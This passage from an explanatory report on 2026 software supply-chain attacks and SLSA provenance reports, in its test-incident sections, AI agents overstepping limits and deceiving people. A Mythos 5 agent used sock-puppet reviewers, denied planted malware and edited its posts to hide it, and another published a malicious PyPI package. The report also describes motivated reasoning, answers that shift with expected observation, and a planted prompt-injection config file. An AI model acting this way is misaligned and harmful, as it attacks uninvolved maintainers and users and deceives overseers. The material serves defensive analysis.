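Filtering by author also doesn't help when the harmful instruction file is already in the repository, or when it comes from a trusted account. Both were true of an attack on Microsoft in June 2026, although it targeted agents and editors on developers' machines rather than agents in CI.

On 19 May somebody used a stolen key to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package on PyPI. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that on 5 June the account of the contributor involved in that theft pushed a commit to the durabletask repository on GitHub. The commit message described a code change, but the commit only added a program for stealing credentials and four configuration files, one each for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and the editor VS Code. Downloading the repository was harmless, but opening it in one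 of those tools could start the program.

Only the file for Cursor was a prompt injection, which worked only if a model read and followed it. The other three used ordinary start-up features, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have protected the developer. A reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the 4.6-megabyte program written on a single line and the mismatch between the commit message and the contents. Kurmi recommends requiring review for every commit and checking such configuration files before opening an unfamiliar repository.

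The harmful commit had been public for hours when GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds. Kurmi documents planted files in only one of them, and GitHub may have disabled many of the others as a precaution, but The Hacker News described the incident as having "impacted 73 Microsoft repositories". The 105 seconds was the time GitHub took to disable the repositories, but Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* relays a claim that the incident was over in that time.

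Disabling the repositories caused an outage, because one of them contained a component that developers around the world use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud, and their CI jobs stopped working. OpenSourceMalware, which first listed the affected repositories, notes that developers spotted the problem before Microsoft commented. Microsoft first called it a policy violation, twelve minutes later called it an "internal management issue", and eventually told The Hacker News that it was investigating "potential malicious content".

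404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that the extent of the breach was unclear, and little more has become public since. Microsoft later restored all the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the content, according to *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*.

Nobody outside Microsoft has established how the attacker was able to use the same contributor's account twice. Kurmi offers three possible explanations. Microsoft may have failed to replace all the stolen credentials in May, as Cline did in February. The attacker may have used another person's access and forged the contributor's name on the commit. Or the contributor may have opened an infected repository in a coding tool and had new credentials stolen. The third explanation would fit Miasma, the campaign Kurmi believes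 was behind the attack, because Miasma's program spreads by using stolen credentials to infect more projects.

Other projects received similar files that month, including a JavaScript component for displaying tables. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes another npm worm that infected packages and also left start-up files for coding agents in a source repository. The center warns that security teams usually ask who installed the bad version, and so miss everyone who only opened the source code.

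## Agents that attempted supply chain attacks during tests

In two security tests made public in the summer of 2026, an agent attacked real open-source software as a way to finish a hacking exercise its operators had given it. No outsider steered the agent or stole its access, whereas a person planted the files in Microsoft's repository and a person wrote the issue title aimed at Cline's agent. Both tests used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

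### A pull request with its own false reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one of the tests in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks, in 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, two of them in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the other 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs.

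Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so the total overstates the number of separate attacks. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

In the most serious run, which lasted about 34 hours, the agent searched GitHub for projects related to the exercise and found a real one that it apparently mistook for part of the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that presented malicious code as a fix for a crash. It could not merge the change itself, so it created false identities to press for a maintainer to accept it, much as someone had done to xz's maintainer.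 It also emailed both maintainers under invented names and tried to get people, or their coding agents, to run harmful code.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, the agent planned to delay the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

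The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

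### A harmful package on PyPI

The other test came to light when Anthropic searched its own records, prompted by a 21 July disclosure from OpenAI that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 reviewed runs in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, and one was a supply chain attack.

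Mythos 5's task in that exercise was to hack a fictional company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but because of a mistake it did. The agent found signs that the company would install a particular package from PyPI, and decided to publish a harmful one for the company to install. On a simulated PyPI, that could have been a legitimate solution, and Anthropic thinks it may have been the intended one.

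The agent could publish a new package without anyone's approval, but it needed an account. It spent most of the session trying to get one, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised from such efforts that this was no longer an exercise.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

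Early in the session, the agent noted in its written reasoning that PyPI's registration checks seemed like those of the real internet. In its next step it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Its reasons included security certificates it didn't recognise, which were genuine, and a system clock showing the year 2026, which was correct. When the scanners began to run its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

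### How the testers had set things up

Neither test had the filters that normally block misuse, because the testers wanted to measure the most the models could do. Mythos 5 still had its ordinary safety training. The tests differed in other ways:

| Condition | AISI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| What the instructions said | Nothing about what was off limits online | That there was no internet access |
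| Permitted way to succeed | Faulty instructions hid it in some runs | Unclear |
| Live monitoring for this behaviour | None | None |
| What the agent needed from others | A maintainer's approval | An account on PyPI |
| What stopped the harmful code | A bystander and a maintainer | PyPI's automatic removal |

Given these conditions, some observers blamed the testers. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's test incidents had different causes but shared a failure to monitor: "You just don't test without monitoring."

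In its July account, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model, and alignment is how reliably the model acts as people intend.) Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed, so they could reasonably treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that, in another of the three incidents, its newest model had stopped by itself after recognising a real target.

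The argument about misinformation doesn't apply well to AISI's test, where internet access was intentional. AISI says that faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Still, the legal news service Out-Law notes that nobody had told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

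### What happened when researchers reran the attacks

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation. It wrote that its claims about the model's beliefs had been too strong, because its only evidence was the model's own statements about them. It had also found a fourth, older incident that its first search missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

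To investigate the PyPI case, Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each result from the session, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session, the agent had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 percent of them.

The researchers then used a method called resampling. They repeatedly restarted the model from the point in the recorded session just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence it saw. When they added more signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to about 88 percent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the added signs.

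Stating outright that the connection led to the public internet had more effect. The agent then never published the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the agent 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three turns of the agent's own work came after it.

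Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran comparable experiments on AISI's case, using a simulated internet. In long sessions, the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. When the summary also included instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

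Anthropic's flat statement was therefore more effective than AISI's 16 additions, possibly because Anthropic put its statement directly before the next action, while AISI put its additions in a long summary. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it would fit the way the effect of Anthropic's scope reminder faded after a few turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 arguments in their answers that the researchers considered plainly invalid. The most common, in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, which supposedly showed that the maintainer was invented for the exercise. Ordinary developers who use coding agents have such files too. In 12 percent, the model again treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation. All the invalid arguments favoured continuing,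 and less capable Anthropic models used them less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning.

In July, Anthropic had found the newest model's decision to stop encouraging, but by September it also seemed less reassuring. When the researchers reran that session from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

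### Which explanation the evidence favours

Better test design would probably have prevented both incidents. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the attack on PyPI. This supports critics of the set-up, but a faulty set-up can't explain why a model would continue an attack after stating that it would harm a real person. By October both organisations accepted that alignment had failed too. AISI (2026) treats the alignment failure as a contributing cause alongside weak test security, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour in AISI's test severe.

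It is still unclear what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak hints that it had doubts it did not write down, but the company does not consider them decisive. The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers described the question as private and 13 percent of the time otherwise.

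The cause of the biased reasoning is also uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found examples of biased reasoning during training, but it found no increase as training went on and no single root cause.

AISI also used 100 simulated security exercises to test whether other models behaved the same way as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved third party in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 percent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

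The rates in AISI's test may not reflect how the models would behave in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it may not have acted as it would on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and could have behaved well for that reason. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely misbehaved in AISI's test, but they did so roughly 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI case, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Neither test gives a good estimate of what the two models would do in someone's repository.

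Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model, and AISI, which ran one of the tests. Both also relied on AI models to simulate the internet and classify the results. A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would therefore be valuable. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case yet. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a different case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

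### What push access would have changed

Neither agent had any permissions on the software it attacked. The agent in AISI's case used a fake reviewer, emails and denials to try to get a merge, which an agent with push access to an unprotected project could have done by itself. If the agent in AISI's case had been working in quaydate with permission to create tags, it could have published a harmful release without persuading anybody.

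The maintainer's refusal worked because the second account's endorsement had no authority in the project. An automated merge process might have been easier to fool. During the attack, the agent claimed in a fake message to other AI agents that the pull request already had approval.

The agent needed no approval to publish on PyPI. Trusted publishing and reviews protect existing packages, and the agent created a new one under its own account. That also limited the damage, because no existing software depended on the new package. A release of quaydate would have gone to people who already install it.

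In AISI's simulations, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. The newer Anthropic models and the other two OpenAI models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that the first three models might attack more often where it is easier. Push access removes several of the obstacles, which is another reason to expect more attacks from agents that have it.

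An agent fixing quaydate's dates has far less reason to attack anyone than one told to break into a network. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI's researchers say their results may not extend beyond security exercises. The more realistic worry for Ines is an agent that can't finish a release and works around the protection blocking it, as Bashi's agents did when they suspended the approval rule to merge their own work. Models also wrongly suspect a simulation outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding of signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal coding traffic.

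For a project, the most practical finding is probably that reminders fade. An instruction file's rule against publishing may lose its influence on an agent after a few turns, while an account without permission to create release tags stays limited for the whole session. Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up may also help. When Anthropic's researchers reran the newest model's session and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

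## What build provenance proves and what it missed in 2026

If a harmful version of quaydate gets past every approval and reaches a registry, a user can check its build provenance to see where it came from. Build provenance is a signed record of the source, workflow and build service that produced a package. In 2026, attackers published harmful packages with genuine provenance. In the best-documented case, TanStack, the record was also accurate.

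### How signing and checking work

Say Ines also publishes a JavaScript version of quaydate on npm. Her release job gets an identity token from GitHub, which it exchanges for permission to upload. The job can also use an identity token to sign provenance through Sigstore, a free public service:

1. The job builds the package and calculates its digest, a short string derived from the package's contents. Changing a single byte of the package would produce a different digest.
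2. The publishing software writes a statement linking that digest to the repository, the commit, the workflow and the build service. Once signed, such a statement is an attestation.
3. The software creates a fresh pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key together with the identity token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, which ties the key to this workflow. The software signs the statement with the private key and then discards that key.
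4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log also shows that the signing happened before the certificate expired.
5. npm publishes the attestation alongside the package.

The certificate is short-lived, so Ines doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. But this also makes the identity token more valuable, because anyone who holds a job's token can sign as the workflow until the token expires.

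To check a package, a user's software recalculates the digest and verifies the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Xygeni's *Build security concepts* separates these cryptographic checks from the further step of comparing the attestation's contents with the user's own policy. For quaydate, a sensible policy would accept only packages that came from Ines's repository and her publishing workflow. Without a policy, the cryptographic checks prove little, because anybody can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository. The guide *Verified Builds* also notes that provenance makes a compromise visible "only if someone verifies it".

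### The SLSA build levels

Build services differ in how well they protect the build and the signing, so two equally valid signatures can deserve different amounts of trust. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification that grades them. SLSA's *Build* defines the current levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guarantees | How hard the record is to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
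| Build Level 0 | Nothing | Nothing | There is no record |
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Users can catch honest mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit | Trivial |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Users can detect tampering after the build | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build Level 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | The platform also protects against tampering during the build | Takes a vulnerability that most attackers couldn't exploit |

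SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases, but concedes that it usually requires significant changes to an existing build platform.

The level depends on the build platform, so a user can't tell it from the signature. Under SLSA's approach, somebody first analyses how the platform works and decides the highest level at which to trust the records it signs. Software can then check individual packages automatically.

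Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also changes whom the user has to trust. At Level 2, the user has to trust every developer who can influence the build steps, because any of them can compromise the build. At Level 3, the user trusts the platform instead. On GitHub, a project can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow rather than writing its own. According to SLSA, the user then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

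A SLSA level doesn't show that the code is well written or that its author is honest, and it doesn't cover a package's dependencies. The hotel booking site could reach Build Level 3 even if quaydate, deep in its dependency tree, had no provenance.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 of its packages, two of each. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) found that the attacker stole no npm credentials from the maintainers. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, which carries the official description of the vulnerability, adds that the publishing workflow was unmodified.

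The attack began with a pull request from an outsider that morning. TanStack had a workflow that built proposed changes to measure how they would affect the size of its code, and it ran with the main repository's privileges. GitHub normally holds a newcomer's CI runs until somebody approves them, and it did hold TanStack's ordinary test workflow, which nobody ever approved. But the size workflow used a type of trigger exempt from that hold, so the attacker's code ran without review.

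The attacker's code then altered the repository's cache of downloaded libraries. Whoever wrote the size workflow had seen the danger of running outsiders' code and tried to give that job read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't cover the cache. At 11:29 the job saved the altered libraries in a cache that the release job also used. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.

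Nothing more happened until 19:15, nearly eight hours later, when a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The release job loaded the altered libraries, and the code hidden in them took the job's identity token and published directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second ordinary merge started another release run, which published the second set of versions.

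GitHub recorded both runs as failures, but the packages still had valid attestations that named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user whose policy required only those three things would have accepted the harmful versions.

The harmful commit was listed under the author name "claude", with a made-up address. Linsley points out that this was not Anthropic's Claude. Git, the system that records commits, accepts any author name, so the name is not evidence that an agent took part.

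Installing one of the packages ran code that collected credentials and tried to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. SLSA says the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath.

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) traces the first run of the harmful code on the company's CI machines to 19:21, within a minute or so of the first release. The company replaced the credentials it thought had leaked but missed one. Somebody used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

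An outside researcher publicly reported the harmful packages at about 19:50. Linsley describes this as roughly 20 minutes after publication, but by the postmortem's own timeline it was nearly half an hour after the first release. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It also couldn't withdraw most of the versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers delete packages that others depend on. Those versions stayed installable until npm's staff removed them.

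Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer.

### Level 2 or Level 3

Several reports at the time said that the harmful packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If that had been true, the case would have badly damaged SLSA's highest build level. SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid, but says that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. npm's provenance comes from a hosted platform and users can verify the signature, which is all that Level 2 asks. Level 3 adds isolation, and SLSA lists three isolation rules that the attack violated:

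- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. At TanStack, the job that measured code size altered the cache for the release job.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. With Sigstore, a job's identity token largely takes the place of a permanent signing key, and the attacker's code could take the token from inside the release job.
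- One build must not be able to persist into a later build or influence its environment. The attacker's code stayed in the cache for most of the day and then ran during a release.

SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its highest level, but the specification supports its position here. It requires a Level 3 platform to keep builds from influencing one another "even within the same project", and TanStack lacked that protection. The reports that TanStack's builds met Level 3 were therefore wrong.

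The mistake is easy to make because an attestation looks much the same at either level and people use the terms loosely. Teams that mention SLSA without naming a level are usually talking about Level 2, according to the conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*.

SLSA claims only that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this particular route into the release job. The build levels don't cover the unsafe trigger that let the attacker in, and an attacker who gets that far can also steal any publishing credentials within reach. If the harmful code had instead been in a library that TanStack chose to use, even a Level 3 platform would have built it and recorded the build accurately.

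The trigger was a well-known problem. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) attributes five compromises to this trigger and a related one, which together tie for the most common root cause. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that GitHub had warned about the trigger for years and that TanStack admitted it had been careless. TanStack removed the trigger, turned off its caches and planned to name code owners for its workflow files. The cache weakness was also publicly known. Linsley credits Khan, who later reported the flaw in Cline's setup, with documenting this type of attack in 2024.

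GitHub changed both defaults the month after the attack. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard code-fetching tool that refuses to fetch an outsider's code in the most common unsafe arrangements. Projects can opt out. Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that runs a non-collaborator can start may no longer write to the main branch's cache. That should close the routes through the cache at TanStack and Cline.

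The cache change is an improvement, but it doesn't bring the platform up to Level 3. Runs started by an ordinary push can still write to the shared cache, so GitHub's new rule protects a project from outsiders but not from its own collaborators or an agent with push access. A project that needs isolation between all its builds must still use a Level 3 builder.

### Bitwarden: an unsettled record

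Bitwarden is a password manager, and companies use its command-line tool to supply passwords and keys to their CI jobs. On 22 April 2026, three weeks before the TanStack attack, somebody published a malicious version of the tool, 2026.4.0, on npm. Bitwarden says this version was available from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time and that it found no evidence that anyone had accessed users' stored passwords. According to a reply on its forum, the version was downloaded 334 times.

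The malicious version was probably available for longer than Bitwarden's statement suggests. SafeDep's *Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Compromise* cites npm's record, which shows the version appearing at 5:22 p.m., four minutes after a suspicious change to the publishing workflow. SafeDep also describes evidence that the attacker repackaged the previous release with harmful code, so Bitwarden's normal build process probably never produced this version.

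How the attacker got in is less certain. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* treats the release as part of an attack on the security company Checkmarx. Bitwarden used one of Checkmarx's CI components, but Borecraft (2026) cautions that Bitwarden never named it as the cause and that the security company Socket said only that it "appears" to have been. Borecraft also reports that Khan described the case as the first known compromise of a package that used npm's trusted publishing.

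The sources don't establish whether the harmful version had provenance. A blog post, *Bitwarden CLI was malicious on npm for 93 minutes*, says it had valid provenance, but the post relies partly on guesses about how the attack worked. Raj (2026) provides better evidence in *The Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Attack*, which examines five successive edits to the publishing workflow. An early version of the workflow was set to generate provenance and a later one was not. Raj couldn't tie a particular run to the release, so either version of the workflow might have produced it.

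Bitwarden is therefore a good example of an attacker using a project's publishing process, but a poor example of a harmful package with valid provenance. If the release did have an attestation, it would have shown that a workflow in Bitwarden's repository uploaded the package, but not that the workflow compiled it from Bitwarden's code.

### @7nohe: an outsider's code in the release job

The evidence is much clearer for @7nohe, the JavaScript code generator whose release workflow any GitHub user could start. The ten harmful versions appeared within about twenty minutes on 28 August 2026. Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) reports eight of them, available for about three hours.

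The compromised release of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen had valid npm provenance, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. Sharma (2026) confirms in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that the provenance named the project's real release workflow.

This attack was simpler than the one on TanStack, and Level 3 isolation probably wouldn't have stopped it. The attacker didn't have to get from one build into another, because the project's own workflow fetched the outsider's code, installed its dependencies and published the result. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the TanStack attack within minutes, but it might have missed this one, because Sharma found that these runs reached their publishing steps successfully.

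The provenance identified the workflow but not the attacker. About a day before the attack, Australian police had arrested members of the group responsible for earlier waves of the same malware. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) leaves open whether someone used the group's leftover access or a different attacker had copied its tools.

### Accurate provenance for a harmful build

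Provenance records what the build service observed. At TanStack, the attestations correctly showed that the expected workflow ran on the main branch. They could not show that somebody had altered the libraries the job was using, because the service had not detected the change. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the same point about the packages published under Red Hat's name in June. The certificates were accurate, and Red Hat's pipeline really had built the packages with malware inside.

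A stricter check of the same attestation wouldn't have helped TanStack's users, because the repository, workflow and branch were all the right ones. According to SLSA, once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can make up for it.

The limit matters even more when an agent has push access, because the build may then work as intended. If Ines's agent commits harmful code to quaydate and creates a release tag, the job will build that commit correctly, and the provenance will be true at both Level 2 and Level 3. You need source provenance, a separate record of how code entered the repository, to find out whether anyone reviewed the commit.

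Build provenance is still useful against some attacks. SLSA's main argument for Level 2 is that it ties a package to its stated source repository. Some attackers publish a package on a public registry under the name of a company's internal one, hoping the company's computers will install it by mistake. They can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. Checking provenance can also expose a release made with a stolen upload key, like the one used against Cline, because the key alone isn't enough to obtain a certificate in the name of the project's workflow.

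This protection works only for users who know which repository to expect. According to its documentation, SLSA doesn't directly address packages whose names resemble those of popular packages. An attacker can build such a package in a public repository and give it truthful provenance, so a user who mistypes the name and checks only for a valid signature would see nothing wrong.

SLSA also says that provenance for every dependency would have prevented the method used against event-stream, because the harmful version of flatmap-stream didn't match its public source code. That is correct, but the attacker owned flatmap-stream and could have put the harmful code in its repository as well. Provenance would then have matched, though anyone reading the source could have noticed the code. Forcing attackers to publish their harmful code is a modest benefit, and it depends on somebody reading the code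 of small libraries.

Provenance also helps investigators after an attack. In the @7nohe case, Sharma traced the harmful packages to a named workflow and matched its runs to npm's timestamps within seconds. For Bitwarden, where it isn't clear that an attestation ever existed, researchers had to work from a series of edits to a workflow file, and Raj could not say which run had published the package. Knowing which run published a package helps maintainers find out what went wrong and which credentials to replace, but at Grafana Labs the harmful code executed within about a minute of TanStack's first bad release.

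## What can be proved about code an agent wrote or approved

Build provenance identifies the commit behind a package but not how that commit got into the repository. On 4 August 2026 an attacker exploited this gap in keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. Jha (2026), in *keyv cacheable npm supply chain attack*, reports that someone who controlled the maintainer's GitHub account pushed a credential-stealing program straight to the main branch. The project's own workflow built and released it as version 6.0.0, with a valid attestation. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the public record of the case, notes that provenance "attests build integrity, not source integrity". The keyv build worked as intended, whereas at TanStack the attacker had interfered with the build.

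Ordinary installations of keyv still fetched version 5.6.0, which limited the harm from that package. But the program spread by itself, and Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, counted 434 affected packages. A user would need source provenance, the signed record of how a commit entered a repository, to find out whether anyone had reviewed a commit like this, whoever wrote it.

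### SLSA's source levels

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades how a project controls changes to its code. The code-hosting platform issues the records and has to do so at the time of each change, so a maintainer can't write a more flattering history later. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What a user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source Level 1 | A version control system such as Git | Exactly which version of the code they have |
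| Source Level 2 | An unbroken history and a signed record of each change | When a branch changed and who changed it |
| Source Level 3 | Protection rules that the platform enforces continuously | Which rules applied to each change |
| Source Level 4 | Agreement from two trusted persons on every change to a protected branch | That nobody changed the code alone |

At Level 3 a project chooses its own rules, such as requiring tests to pass, but the platform has to enforce them continuously. If somebody adds a commit while a rule is off, the project has to restart its record for that rule. Bashi's script suspended the approval requirement for ten seconds. Anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have found the requirement in place, but source provenance would have shown the gap, provided administrators couldn't also tamper with the records. Under SLSA, users should accept a platform's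 claims only if they trust its safeguards against such tampering.

The levels apply to particular branches. A platform may have no record for a commit on an unprotected branch, and the missing record is useful information. A user who required source provenance could have refused the packages published under Red Hat's name in June, because their release bypassed the protected main branch.

Few users can insist on source provenance. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) described its own source tooling as an unfinished proof of concept. The specification now standardises a short summary stating which level a commit meets, but it leaves the format of the detailed records to each platform. Its example of a record showing who made a change is still labelled "TBD". The summary's list of permitted values omits the specification's Level 4, probably because of an editing slip. Neither PyPI nor npm checks source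 provenance before accepting a release.

Level 4 was contentious even within the SLSA team, which called two-party review controversial in its community and at first deferred it. One difficulty is that a project with a single maintainer can't reach Level 4.

### What SLSA requires when an agent takes part

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires either a trusted author and a different trusted reviewer, or two trusted reviewers. A change therefore needs approval from one other trusted person if a trusted person wrote it, and from two if an agent did. An agent's approval does not count towards Level 4, so a project that lets Copilot's approval satisfy GitHub's review requirement may follow GitHub's rules without meeting Level 4.

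SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", which is automation that a project authorises to act in specific contexts. A project may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a rule such as two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. Each does one narrow job fairly predictably.

It is unclear whether a coding agent could qualify. The definition requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or codebase. A vendor's agent might pass if "codebase" means only the vendor's program. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the request, the repository's instruction files and any outside text it reads, none of which the definition mentions, and one person can change any of them. Planted files easily swayed the agents in *GitInject*, so a project that exempted its coding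 agent on the narrow reading would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

SLSA's chapter on threats is stricter than its definition. It recommends that two people review changes even when a robot wrote them, and that projects remove exceptions to prevent their abuse. It also tells projects to ensure that nobody can "control or influence" several accounts with review rights, and names robot accounts as a common way to do so.

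The lower levels don't require anyone to read the code. Ines could make quaydate's main branch require passing tests and an agent's approval, have the platform enforce both continuously, and apparently reach Source Level 3 with no human review. She could be candid about this, because the specification lets her publish a property that she defines, stating that an agent reviewed each change. A user who saw only "Source Level 3" could easily assume more human involvement than there was.

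Borrowed accounts are also a problem at Level 4. If Ines's agent pushes a change with her login and a friend's agent approves it with the friend's login, the platform will record two trusted persons, though perhaps neither has read the change.

### Signatures and names on commits

A signed commit shows that whoever made it could use a particular private key. GitHub compares the signature with the keys it has on file and displays a "Verified" badge if one matches. If the agent on Ines's laptop can use her signing key, its commits will be marked Verified as hers, whether or not she has seen them.

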